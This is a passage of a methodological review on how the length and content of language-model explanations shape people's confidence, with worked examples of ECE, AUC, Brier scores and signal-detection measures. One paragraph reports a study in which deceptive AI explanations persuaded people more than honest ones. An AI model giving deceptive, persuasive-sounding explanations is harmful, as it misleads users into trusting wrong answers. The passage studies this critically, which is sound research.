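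Ding and colleagues conclude that citations raised trust even when they were random, but their regression only weakly supports this. In the supplement, they estimate that valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points and that random ones raised it by 0.27 points less. That leaves a gain of about 0.13 points for random citations over none. They report no test of this gain, and with standard errors of about 0.09 on both estimates, it could easily be chance. The regression also treats ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

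Stronger evidence is that people checked citations for only 9.8% of the answers that had any, so most of the rise in trust must come from people who did not know where the citations led. The low rate of checking also makes the gap between valid and random citations puzzling. If the gap came only from people discovering irrelevant sources, each discovery would have had to lower trust by almost three points. Yet answers whose random citations people had checked still averaged 7.55. Part of the gap is probably a chance difference between the groups.

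### Explanations for the wrong case

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) matched average length exactly, although its readers were language models rather than people. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 judged how far off a forecast of a household's electricity use would be. Some judgements came with an explanation of that forecast, and others with an explanation of a different one. Both conditions used the same set of explanations, shuffled among the forecasts in the second, so their average length was identical.

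On a five-point scale, the models' confidence averaged 3.81 without an explanation, 3.90 with a mismatched one and 3.95 with the right one. Accuracy was 45.0%, 45.8% and 47.9%, with no significant differences. Lukassen and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to the presence of text, but for mismatched explanations the rise was small and just short of significance (p = .051). Mismatched explanations also still have content, since they give specific reasons for another week's forecast.

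People often react badly when an explanation's content is wrong rather than missing. In *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020), participants agreed with an AI's answers about videos less often when its explanations were poor than when it gave none, although its accuracy was the same. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) reports that random explanations lowered trust in a classifier that was right 76% of the time.

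An empty explanation gives no evidence that the system understood the case, but a nonsensical one is evidence that it misunderstood. That may be why the diet app's empty reasons did not put people off. Even explanations that sound sensible can fail to persuade. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues gave people plausible but unfaithful explanations of an AI's predictions about Eurovision songs, and fewer people followed the AI than when it gave no explanation. In *The Drawback of Insight* (2024), people who were less comfortable with new technology agreed with an AI more when it gave no explanation than when it gave either an empty or an informative one.

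Content can also change beliefs when explanations are similar in length. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, showed 1,192 people true and false statements with feedback from an AI. Its honest and deceptive explanations did not differ significantly in word count, but the deceptive ones were more persuasive. Deceptive explanations were less credible when they did not logically support their conclusion.

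### From no explanation to a longer one

Suppose readers trust an empty explanation as much as an informative one of the same length. This suggests that content made little difference, but it does not show that length made any, because both groups read the same number of words. Comparing the empty explanation with no explanation does vary the word count, but readers may only want to see that there is some reason for the system's output, and ten words may satisfy them as well as a hundred. The similar ratings for one citation and five are consistent with that possibility. Testing it would require empty explanations of several lengths, such as 15, 60 and 140 words.

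Even then, the results might not apply to an explanation that already has content, because readers may treat filler differently when it surrounds good reasons. Padding experiments, such as the one with peer reviews, test this case more directly. Experiments with empty explanations are more relevant to the eight-word cart explanation, which gives no reason. Adding a reason to it might raise trust even if the reason were circular, as seems to have happened in the diet app.

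## How do calibration and discrimination help tell a cue from evidence?

A cue and usable evidence can both raise readers' average confidence, but only evidence should improve discrimination. To tell them apart, researchers have to measure discrimination separately from *calibration*, which is how closely confidence matches the rate of correct answers.

### Three ways to score the same ratings

The usual measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. Researchers sort the ratings into bins, such as 0.6 to 0.8, and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

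ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |confₘ − accₘ|

Here m is the bin number, nₘ is the number of ratings in bin m, and N is the total number of ratings. Confₘ is the average confidence in bin m, and accₘ is the share of its answers that are correct. Σ means the sum over all bins. The vertical bars make every gap positive, so a gap adds the same amount to ECE whether people are overconfident or underconfident.

*Signed bias* keeps the direction:

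signed bias = mean confidence − share of answers that are correct

A positive value means overconfidence. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes a version with the opposite sign and notes that its size never exceeds ECE. If the size is smaller than ECE, people are overconfident in one part of the scale and underconfident in another, and the two partly cancel.

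The standard measure of discrimination is the *AUC*. It compares every correct answer with every wrong one:

AUC = (W + ½T) / (n₁ × n₀)

With n₁ correct answers and n₀ wrong ones, there are n₁ × n₀ pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. W is the number of pairs in which the correct answer got the higher rating, and T is the number of ties. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUC as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn correct answer has a higher rating than a randomly drawn wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

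ECE alone is a poor measure of how longer explanations affect readers. Suppose longer explanations raise every rating by 0.15, moving readers' average from 0.61 to 0.76. If the AI is right half the time, signed bias grows from +0.11 to +0.26 and calibration gets worse. If the AI is right 80% of the time and readers are underconfident across the scale, bias shrinks from −0.19 to −0.04 and calibration improves. Readers respond to length identically in both cases, and only the difficulty of the questions differs. Because researchers choose the questions, they partly determine whether readers look overconfident. Steyvers and colleagues, for instance, deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and GPT-3.5 got 55% of its set right.

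A low ECE doesn't show that readers can spot errors. Someone who has heard that an AI is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence in every answer has an ECE of about zero and an AUC of 0.5. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) mention this weakness in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* and add that ECE depends on how researchers draw the bins.

Calibration can also improve a lot while discrimination barely changes. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports the confidence of the model GPT-4.1 in 554 of its own decisions, 296 of them correct. Its raw confidence averaged 0.973, for a signed bias of +0.438. A standard correction that softens extreme probabilities brought the bias to −0.003, but AUC changed little, from 0.644 to 0.623. ECE fell only from 0.442 to 0.157, so the bias was near zero because the remaining errors in both directions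 cancelled out.

### Ten answers, rated three times

Suppose a reader rates ten answers, six of them correct, after reading short explanations. The table shows those ratings and what they would become with longer explanations in two cases. If length is purely a cue, every rating rises by 0.15. If the extra text is purely evidence, ratings rise by 0.10 for the correct answers and fall by 0.15 for the wrong ones.

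| | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Mean | Signed bias | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short explanations | 0.80, 0.70, 0.70, 0.60, 0.60, 0.50 | 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.40 | 0.61 | +0.01 | 0.73 |
| Longer, length is a cue | 0.95, 0.85, 0.85, 0.75, 0.75, 0.65 | 0.85, 0.75, 0.65, 0.55 | 0.76 | +0.16 | 0.73 |
| Longer, extra text is evidence | 0.90, 0.80, 0.80, 0.70, 0.70, 0.60 | 0.55, 0.45, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.61 | +0.01 | 1.00 |

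With short explanations, the correct answer has the higher rating in 15 of the 24 pairs and ties in five, so AUC is (15 + 2.5) / 24 = 0.73. Adding 0.15 to every rating doesn't change their order, so AUC stays at 0.73. In the evidence case, every correct answer is rated higher than every wrong one, so AUC is 1. Someone who looked only at average confidence would conclude that the evidence had no effect.

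If each distinct rating has its own bin, ECE is 0.09 for the short explanations, 0.17 for the cue and 0.31 for the evidence. The evidence has the worst score even though the reader can now tell every right answer from every wrong one. A reader who can do that should give ratings close to 1 and 0, and this reader's ratings are still too close to the middle. Putting all ten ratings into one bin lowers the ECE for the evidence from 0.31 to 0.01.

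The Brier score avoids the worst of this. It is the average squared difference between each rating and the truth, with a correct answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The score is 0.21 for the short explanations, 0.23 for the cue and 0.11 for the evidence. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) shows how to split it into parts. One part depends only on how often the answers are correct. The calibration part penalizes confidence that doesn't match accuracy, and it grows from 0.02 to 0.05 with the cue. The resolution part rewards giving different ratings to answers that differ in accuracy. It stays at 0.06 with the cue but reaches 0.24 with the evidence.

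Real explanations may well supply a cue and some evidence at once. Average confidence and AUC would then both rise, but the rise in AUC would not show how much of the extra confidence came from length.

### Moving the threshold or seeing better

Signal detection theory makes the same distinction for yes-or-no decisions. It describes an observer who has some impression of how strong the evidence is, and says yes when the impression exceeds a threshold. Here the question is whether to accept the AI's answer. A *hit* is accepting a correct answer and a *false alarm* is accepting a wrong one. With H for the hit rate and FA for the false-alarm rate, *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

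d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(FA))

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is how far apart right and wrong answers seem to the reader, and 0 means the reader cannot tell them apart. The response criterion, c, is the position of the threshold, and a negative c means a tendency to accept. A pure cue would lower c and leave d′ unchanged, while usable evidence would raise d′.

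Palod and colleagues' acceptance rates for exam answers show both kinds of change. With the answer alone, the rates give a d′ of 0.16 and a c of −0.18. Adding an argument for the answer raised d′ to 0.44 and lowered c to −0.42, so readers distinguished right from wrong answers better but also became readier to accept any answer. With arguments for and against, d′ was 0.54 and c was −0.19, which is close to a pure gain in sensitivity, although the groups were small.

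AUC extends this idea to ratings on a scale by treating every rating as a possible threshold. If the reader of the short explanations accepts everything rated 0.70 or more, the hit rate is 3 in 6 and the false-alarm rate is 1 in 4. At 0.60 or more, the rates are 5 in 6 and 2 in 4. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every threshold produces a curve, and AUC is the area under it. Adding 0.15 to every rating gives the same pairs of rates at thresholds 0.15 higher, so the curve does not change.

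Psychologists who study metacognition, people's awareness of their own thinking, have long faced the same problem. They ask people to make a judgement and then rate their confidence in it. Fleming and Lau distinguish metacognitive bias, the general level of confidence, from metacognitive sensitivity, the ability to tell one's own right judgements from wrong ones. In their example, someone is right 60% of the time and gives 90% confidence to every right judgement and 80% to every wrong one. This person is overconfident by 26 points on average, yet has an AUC of 1.

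The same formulas apply in studies of AI explanations, with the AI's answer in place of the person's own judgement. Fleming and Lau recommend comparing metacognitive sensitivity with how well the person does the task, because it is easier to spot one's mistakes on an easy task. This comparison is harder to make in studies of AI explanations, because a reader judging an AI's answer may have no answer of their own.

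### Accepting or rejecting advice

Many experiments record only whether people follow the AI, without any confidence rating. The equivalent test is whether an explanation changes acceptance more for correct advice than for wrong advice. Researchers usually fit a model of this form:

log-odds of accepting = a + b × E + r × R + g × (E × R)

E is 1 if there is an explanation and 0 if not, and R is 1 if the advice is right and 0 if it is wrong. The number a sets the starting level, b is the effect of an explanation when the advice is wrong, and r is how much more readily people accept right advice than wrong advice when there is no explanation. The interaction, g, is the extra effect of an explanation when the advice is right. If g is zero, an explanation multiplies the odds of acceptance by the same factor for right and wrong advice, as a cue would.

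Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, ran this test with 240 people who judged whether used cars were overpriced. Each person saw 16 listings with advice from GPT-5.1, which was right on 12 and wrong on four. Half the participants also saw explanations. Separately, half saw the AI's conclusions from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone, as well as its overall verdict.

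With explanations, people followed correct advice 74.6% of the time, up from 69.9% without them, and wrong advice 62.3% of the time, up from 60.0%. The interaction was positive but not significant (g = 0.143, p = .387; elsewhere the paper gives 0.138 and .404).

People nevertheless made about 3 percentage points more correct decisions with explanations. Most of that gain came from the AI's accuracy, because a rise of 4.7 points on the 75% of listings where the AI was right outweighs a rise of 2.3 points on the 25% where it was wrong. If the AI had been right about only a quarter of the listings, the same changes in behaviour would have slightly lowered the number of correct decisions, so a gain in correct decisions does not prove better discrimination.

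*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) provides a contrast. Its 308 participants answered obscure factual questions with help from a chatbot that gave either the answer alone or the answer with an explanation, links to sources, or both. The table restates some results from the two experiments in signal detection terms.

| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ | c |
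|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues: no explanation | 69.9% | 60.0% | 0.27 | −0.39 |
| Mishra and colleagues: explanation | 74.6% | 62.3% | 0.35 | −0.49 |
| Mishra and colleagues: overall verdict only | 69.8% | 58.1% | 0.31 | −0.36 |
| Mishra and colleagues: separate verdicts too | 74.7% | 64.2% | 0.30 | −0.51 |
| Kim and colleagues: answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Kim and colleagues: explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
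| Kim and colleagues: sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |

Showing the separate verdicts about the cars shifted the criterion but left sensitivity unchanged, as a cue would. Showing sources had nearly the opposite effect. It raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, a significant interaction (p = .002). In both experiments, explanations mainly made people more willing to accept answers, with a small rise in d′ that could be due to chance. The negative d′ values arose because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, so participants' hunches favoured the wrong answers.

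Such a test has to measure acceptance. Kim and colleagues found a highly significant interaction between explanations and the chatbot's correctness when they analysed whether people's final answers were correct. Explanations helped when the chatbot was right and hurt when it was wrong, but people would produce the same pattern if they accepted more of the chatbot's answers, whether right or wrong. Kim and colleagues report no significant interaction when the outcome is agreement with the chatbot.

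Acceptance rates also include people who would have given the same answer without any advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by examining cases in which people first disagreed with the AI. Across ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos, people switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% when it was wrong. That gives a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63, which indicates a strong reluctance to accept the AI's answer. By contrast, c is negative in every row of the table. Four of the datasets also included explanations, with 16 versions and more than 50,000 decisions, and Berger and colleagues found no consistent change in sensitivity or criterion.

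None of these experiments isolates length. Mishra and colleagues compared the car explanations, which had 10 to 60 words, with no explanation, so they tested the effect of having an explanation. The same analysis would work for comparing long explanations with short ones.

### How the scores can go wrong

A confidence scale stops at 100%, and a strong cue can push many ratings to that limit. Suppose the cue adds 0.40 to each of the ten ratings in the example, capped at 1.00. Five correct answers and two wrong ones then share the top rating, and AUC falls from 0.73 to 0.69. The reader appears slightly worse at spotting errors, but the drop is caused only by the scale's upper limit.

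The treatment of ties matters more. The formula that Steyvers and colleagues print gives credit only for pairs in which the correct answer has the higher rating, so ties get none. That formula gives an AUC of 0.63 instead of 0.73 for the short explanations, and 0.46 in the crowded case, which looks worse than guessing. A reader who gave every answer the same rating would score 0 instead of 0.5. Standard software usually gives ties half credit, so the values they report may not follow the printed formula. But if one kind of explanation leads people to repeat the same round number more often, a score that gives ties no credit will differ between explanations even when discrimination doesn't.

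AUC may also be less independent of average confidence than the theory implies. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, recoded people's real confidence ratings of their own decisions to be generally higher or lower. AUC was about half a standard deviation higher, on average, with the higher ratings. A small rise in AUC along with a large rise in confidence could therefore be a by-product of how people use the scale.

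Another difficulty is that each person usually rates few answers. Rahnev split people's ratings in half and checked whether both halves ranked people similarly. The correlation between halves, averaged over 17 measures of metacognition, was 0.86 with 100 ratings and 0.42 with 50. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues that varied length, each person rated 40 answers, about 13 at each of three lengths. With seven right answers and six wrong ones, someone who is guessing will typically get an AUC about 0.17 above or below 0.5.

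That would ruin a study of which people discriminate best. It does less harm to a comparison of long and short explanations, because the errors largely average out over many people. Rahnev similarly argues that low reliability is not necessarily a problem when the same people are in both conditions, though each measurement still needs to be precise enough.

Pooling everyone's ratings before calculating AUC creates a different error. If one person rates a right answer 0.9 and a wrong one 0.8, and a more cautious person rates them 0.5 and 0.4, each has a perfect AUC. Pooling their ratings gives an AUC of 0.75, because the cautious person's right answer ranks below the other person's wrong one. Steyvers and colleagues calculated AUC for each person, but they calculated ECE for whole groups because individuals had too few ratings to fill the bins. In a group's ECE, one person's overconfidence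 can cancel another's underconfidence.

### When the test finds no difference

The case for a cue depends on discrimination staying the same, which a nonsignificant test doesn't establish. Mishra and colleagues had only 960 decisions about wrong advice, on 16 different cars. The 95% confidence interval for their interaction runs from about −0.18 to 0.47. At the upper end, explanations would multiply the odds of acceptance 1.6 times as much for right advice as for wrong.

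Mishra and colleagues say they treat effects too small for their study to detect "not as evidence of absence". But they conclude that explanations did not improve people's ability to tell right advice from wrong, which is a stronger claim than the interaction test can support. They also describe the effect of explanations as "more targeted", because the rise for right advice was significant (p = .007) and the rise for wrong advice was not (p = .515). That claim is also too strong, because there were three times as many decisions about right advice, so a rise of the same size would be easier to detect there, and the direct comparison of the two effects found no significant difference.

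An *equivalence test* is more suitable. Researchers decide in advance how small an effect must be to ignore, then test whether they can rule out anything larger. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) used a one-sided version to study whether flawed explanations make people worse at predicting an AI's decisions. The limit was a drop in accuracy of 0.10, or two more errors in 20 trials. Combining this test with an ordinary one allows four conclusions: a meaningful drop, a real but small drop, no meaningful drop, or not enough data to say.

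By this standard, the car experiment is inconclusive unless we ignore fairly large effects. Its data rule out only interactions above about 0.41. An interaction of that size would raise acceptance of right advice from 70% to 78% without changing acceptance of wrong advice.

A *Bayes factor* compares two hypotheses directly:

Bayes factor = probability of the data if there is an effect / probability of the data if there is none

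Steyvers and colleagues report moderate evidence that length did not change discrimination. They count a Bayes factor above 3 as moderate evidence for an effect and one above 10 as strong evidence. A Bayes factor below 1/3 is moderate evidence for no effect, and one below 1/10 is strong evidence. A value close to 1 means that the data fit both hypotheses about equally well, so a Bayes factor can distinguish evidence of no effect from a lack of evidence.

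A Bayes factor depends on an assumption about how large the effect would be if there were one. For the interaction in the car experiment, suppose that possible effects follow a bell curve centered on zero. With a standard deviation of 0.2, which makes small effects likely, the Bayes factor is about 0.8, and the data provide almost no evidence either way. With a standard deviation of 1, which allows for very large effects, it is about 0.23, which is moderate evidence of no effect, but mainly evidence against a large one. A Bayes factor below 1/3 can therefore be compatible with a small gain in discrimination. To exclude such a gain, researchers need an equivalence test with a narrow limit or a Bayes factor that assumes small effects.

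### Good reasons for wrong answers

Even a precise finding of higher confidence and unchanged discrimination would not prove that readers had used length as a cue. Persuasive reasons have the same effect if a model can supply them equally well for wrong answers. The experiment by Kim and colleagues shows how easily this can happen. To get explanations, they asked ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, using the same wording for right and wrong answers. Participants then rated how well the chatbot justified its answer on a seven-point scale. With explanations, the ratings were 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones, compared with 2.58 and 2.81 without explanations.

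At least some of these people paid attention to the content. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million. People accepted wrong answers less often with these explanations than with consistent ones or with no explanation. Someone judging only by length would have had no reason to accept them less often. The other nine explanations had no such contradiction, and acceptance rates cannot show whether their reasons or their length persuaded people.

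## What did the main experiment on AI explanations find, and does it isolate length?

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) first described their experiments in *The Calibration Gap between Model and Human Confidence in Large Language Models*, which covered two language models and 240 participants. The final version, *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025 and covered three models and 301 participants.

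The final version gives strong evidence that people were more confident in an answer when its explanation was longer. But the design does not isolate length, because the longer explanations also gave more reasons, and sometimes different ones. The argument that people used length as a cue depends on a separate finding that the longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

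### How the experiments worked

Each participant judged a language model's answers to 40 questions. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test for language models that ranges from high-school to professional level. GPT-4o mini gave short answers to general-knowledge questions from Trivia QA. All three models are now well out of date.

Participants saw the question with the model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. They then answered the question themselves, using the model's response and their own knowledge.

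Steyvers and colleagues also measured model confidence, the probability that the model assigned to its answer. For the multiple-choice questions, they took this from the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D. To include enough questions on which the models were unsure, they chose questions that covered the range of confidence fairly evenly. GPT-4o got 63% of the 336 questions chosen for it right, compared with 85% of the 5,000 it had originally answered.

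### Two gaps between people and models

In an announcement from the researchers' university, Steyvers describes the *calibration gap* as the mismatch between what models know and what people think the models know (UC Irvine, 2025). The *discrimination gap* concerns how well people and models can tell correct answers from wrong ones. The researchers measure both gaps by comparing the ECE and AUC of human confidence with those of model confidence.

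Experiment 1 measured both gaps using explanations that each model gave for its answers without instructions about length or certainty.

| | ECE, model confidence | ECE, human confidence | AUC, model confidence | AUC, human confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.781 | 0.593 |

The calibration gap was large for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2. People rated the two models' answers 0.77 and 0.75 on average, although only about half were correct. For GPT-4o the gap was small, perhaps because more of its answers were right, which brought high ratings closer to its actual accuracy. But people were no better at picking out GPT-4o's errors, and its discrimination gap was the largest of the three.

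### Three lengths and three levels of certainty

Experiment 2 varied both the length of the explanations and how sure the model sounded. The researchers asked the model to explain why it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure of its answer. They set no length limit for the long explanations and asked for as few words as possible in the short ones. A third version had no explanation, only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]."

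The median length was 64 to 115 words for the long explanations and 24 to 34 for the short ones, depending on the model. The bare statements had a median of nine words.

Three lengths crossed with three levels of certainty gave nine explanation styles. Each person saw each question only once, in a single style, but across participants each question appeared about equally often in every style. The long and short versions therefore went with the same questions and answers. This rules out a confounder that arises when a model writes more about questions that are easy for it, because its long explanations then go with correct answers more often.

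People were more confident after long explanations than after short ones (Bayes factor 25), and more confident after short ones than after the bare statement (Bayes factor above 100). Both results are strong evidence of an effect by the researchers' standard. The extra text did not improve discrimination. AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement, and the Bayes factor of 0.23 is moderate evidence of no difference.

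*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) infers from these results that "verbosity functions as a proxy for expertise" and that length and fluency lead people to defer to the text without checking whether they have understood it. That may be right, but the data don't establish it, because the experiment recorded people's ratings and not how they arrived at them. The objections below draw on the researchers' own materials, but Steyvers and colleagues do not raise them.

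### What else changed with length

The researchers generated the long and short explanations with separate prompts, so a short explanation is not an abridged version of the long one. The question about the colliding carts shows how much the two can differ. The explanations compared at the start were those in which GPT-3.5 stated that it was sure. These are the other four that gave reasons:

| Requested certainty | Words | What the explanation offers |
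|---|---|---|
| Somewhat sure, short | 52 | Velocity is a vector; the carts are stuck together and move in the same direction |
| Somewhat sure, long | 189 | The same two points; total momentum stays constant, so the velocities must be equal (a bad argument) |
| Not sure, short | 32 | The carts may have different velocities before and after the collision; the correct answer is D, linear momentum |
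| Not sure, long | 106 | The carts may move in different directions; but they stick together, so velocity is most likely correct |

Comparing the two "somewhat sure" explanations comes fairly close to testing the effect of padding. The short one already includes the reason that settles the question. The long one repeats the conclusion several times and adds an invalid argument, since constant total momentum alone does not make two objects move at the same velocity. If people without much physics were more confident after reading the long one, length would be a plausible reason, although the invalid argument might also have raised their confidence.

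The two "not sure" explanations differ in content as well as length. The short one ends by endorsing an answer other than velocity. The long one raises a doubt about velocity, resolves it, and concludes that velocity is the most likely answer. Although the prompts specified the same level of certainty, the long explanation clearly expresses more. Anyone who gave velocity a higher rating after reading it could have been responding entirely to its content.

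One question isn't enough to tell how common such slips were. But a very short explanation of doubt has little room for anything else, while a longer one can go on to give reasons in favor of the answer. An instruction to be brief may therefore change the message, particularly in this style.

#### The earlier run

The 2024 version of the paper gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. It compared only the long and short explanations, without the bare statements, and did so separately at each level of certainty. For GPT-3.5, whose explanations averaged 770 and 227 characters, length made no clear difference at any level, with all three Bayes factors below 1. For PaLM 2, whose explanations averaged 441 and 123 characters, the researchers report an effect of length only for the "not sure" explanations, where it was very clear, with a Bayes factor above 100.

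The final version used new data for this experiment, since each participant saw nine styles instead of six. Its stronger result comes from comparing the lengths across all three models and all levels of certainty, which makes a small effect easier to detect. The two versions do not contradict each other, because a Bayes factor slightly below 1 is almost no evidence either way. Still, the earlier run suggests that the difference between long and short explanations is small or uneven. Its one clear effect was in the style where extra length is most likely to change the explanation's content.

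The difference between short explanations and the bare statement was clearer, but it is harder to attribute to length. A short explanation adds perhaps 20 words and also gives a reason, which the bare statement doesn't. People may have wanted some reason, as they seem to have with the diet app.

In a third experiment, with 81 participants, the researchers varied how certain an explanation sounded while changing less of the rest. They gave the model its ordinary explanation and asked it to rewrite the text as if it were less or more certain. The three rewritten explanations of the cart answer give the same reasons in almost the same words. But the researchers did not vary length in this experiment, so their comparison of lengths lacks the same control over content.

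### Could people have used the extra content?

The experiment did not hold content constant across explanation lengths, so the argument that participants used length as a cue depends on AUC staying flat across those lengths. The flat AUC is weak evidence if participants lacked the knowledge to use diagnostic information even when the explanations contained it.

Most participants lacked specialist knowledge. In earlier research, online workers without special training answered about 35% of similar multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The median score participants predicted for themselves was 30% to 45%, depending on the topic. In the 2024 version, which reports these figures, participants chose the AI's answer 82% of the time.

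When people did overrule the AI, they were right 32% of the time, while the AI had been right on 45% of those questions, so they would have done better to accept its answer. They still did better than if they had picked randomly from the other three options. That would have been right about 18% of the time, because the AI was wrong on 55% of those questions and a random pick would find the correct option in a third of those cases.

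This modest knowledge probably explains the AUC of 0.57 for the bare statements. The statements gave no reasons, and their stated certainty was unrelated to whether the answer was right, so people could tell right answers from wrong ones only by using the question, the answer and what they already knew. An explanation therefore has to raise AUC above 0.57, not just above 0.5, to show that it helped. The ordinary explanations in Experiment 1 had AUCs of 0.59 to 0.60, which is barely higher, and they were tested on different participants.

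#### When the wording did carry information

Another of the researchers' analyses shows that people could use at least one kind of information. The researchers kept only the ratings for which the stated certainty happened to match the model confidence, so the wording gave some indication of how likely each answer was to be right. For GPT-3.5, they kept "not sure" when model confidence was at most 0.65, "somewhat sure" when it was above 0.65 and at most 0.75, and "sure" when it was above 0.75.

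AUC for these ratings was 0.694 for GPT-3.5, 0.652 for PaLM 2 and 0.689 for GPT-4o, which is 0.05 to 0.11 higher than with ordinary explanations. The researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best scores on the same data, which inflates these figures. AUC for GPT-3.5 was still higher when averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, at 0.649 compared with 0.589 for its ordinary explanations.

So the participants were paying attention, and AUC could rise when the text gave them something useful, which makes the lack of change with length more meaningful. However, people can understand "I am not sure" without knowing any physics, so the analysis does not show that the participants could have used a technical argument.

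#### A contradiction that needs no chemistry

Some wrong answers had warning signs that were easier to spot. One question asked which of four compounds has the wrong name. GPT-3.5 chose Fe(NO₃)₃, which the question correctly called iron(III) nitrate. The ordinary explanation was that the compound should be called iron(III) nitrate, not iron(II) nitrate. A reader only had to look back at the question to see that it already called the compound iron(III) nitrate.

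Two explanations from the 2024 version of Experiment 2, a long "sure" one and a short "somewhat sure" one, contain the same contradiction. The long "somewhat sure" explanation instead claims that the compound should be called iron(III) nitrite, which only someone who knows a little chemistry could tell is false. People without that knowledge therefore had a better chance of catching the error in the short "somewhat sure" explanation than in the long one.

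People who saw only the statement had no contradiction to find. If such contradictions were common and people noticed them, explanations should have improved discrimination. They didn't, so either the contradictions were rare or people missed them. Kim and colleagues' participants did accept wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself, so some readers can use this kind of information.

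Other research suggests that readers often overlook flaws. According to *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people's trust in a model depended mostly on whether they agreed with its conclusion, even when the reasoning was flawed, and those who agreed more detected fewer errors. It is unclear whether agreement made people miss errors, since spotting an error may also lead someone to disagree. In an online fact-checking study of 68 people, *Seeing the reasoning* (2026) found that correct reasoning raised trust, so people can evidently respond to content when they are able to assess it.

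Comparing people who know more with people who know less could test whether a lack of knowledge explains the flat AUC. Steyvers and colleagues made this comparison for overall discrimination, but not for the effect of length. With GPT-3.5, people who expected to get more than half of the questions on a topic right had an AUC of 0.573 on that topic, compared with 0.538 for the rest. The researchers found no evidence that this difference was real and concluded that people who considered themselves knowledgeable were no better at judging the answers. However, the comparison relied on people's estimates of their own expertise, which are a poor substitute for testing it.

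### What the random certainty did

Each question appeared with all three levels of certainty, whether or not the answer was right. This was necessary for measuring the effect of certainty, but it made the ratings noisier. In the 2024 version, average confidence was about 0.5 for explanations with "not sure" wording, compared with 0.75 or more for ordinary explanations. A person could easily rate a right answer below a wrong one just because the right answer came with "not sure" and the wrong one with "sure".

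The noise from the phrases alone is probably small. Suppose ratings average 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80 at the three levels of certainty, with a standard deviation of 0.20 at each level. An AUC that would otherwise be 0.60 then falls to a little under 0.59, and a difference of 0.05 between two lengths shrinks to about 0.04.

But asking the model for a given level of certainty also changed the reasons it gave. To get a "not sure" explanation, the researchers asked the model to explain why it was not sure, even when its answer was right. A long explanation of a right answer could therefore contain an invented doubt, such as the suggestion that carts stuck together might be moving in different directions. In the "sure" style, the model had to argue as firmly for wrong answers as for right ones. A bare statement contains no reasons, so this problem would lower AUC mainly for explanations, and perhaps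 most for long ones.

The ordinary explanations in Experiment 1 fit this account. Many were long too (the one for the cart question has 120 words), and nobody had asked the model to sound more or less certain than usual. Their AUCs were 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.54 for the long explanations in Experiment 2, and the noise from the phrases would explain only a small part of the gap.

The low figure of 0.54 may therefore reflect the artificial certainty more than the effect of long explanations in general. But under the same assumptions as before, the bare statements would have had an AUC of about 0.58 without the random phrases, nearly as high as that of the ordinary explanations. So even after this correction, 100 or so words of reasoning seem to have helped these readers very little in judging whether the answer was right.

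A cleaner comparison would use only the ratings of explanations that expressed certainty. That would remove the differences in stated certainty and most of the invented doubts. Each participant gave only four or five such ratings per length, too few to calculate an AUC for each person, but a statistical model could combine all participants' ratings.

### Is the flat result precise enough?

The Bayes factor of 0.23 does not rule out a small improvement in discrimination, but we can use the AUCs to estimate roughly how large it could be. Chance typically moves one person's AUC by about 0.17, so if at least 100 people took part in Experiment 2, the margin of error for the average difference between two lengths would be about 0.05 or less.

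The observed AUC was 0.03 higher with the bare statement than with the long explanation. Plausible values for the effect of long explanations range from lowering AUC by 0.08 to raising it by 0.02, whereas stated certainty raised AUC by at least 0.05 when it matched model confidence. So the long explanations in this experiment probably did not contain much information that these readers could use, which is a firmer conclusion than the Bayes factor alone would support.

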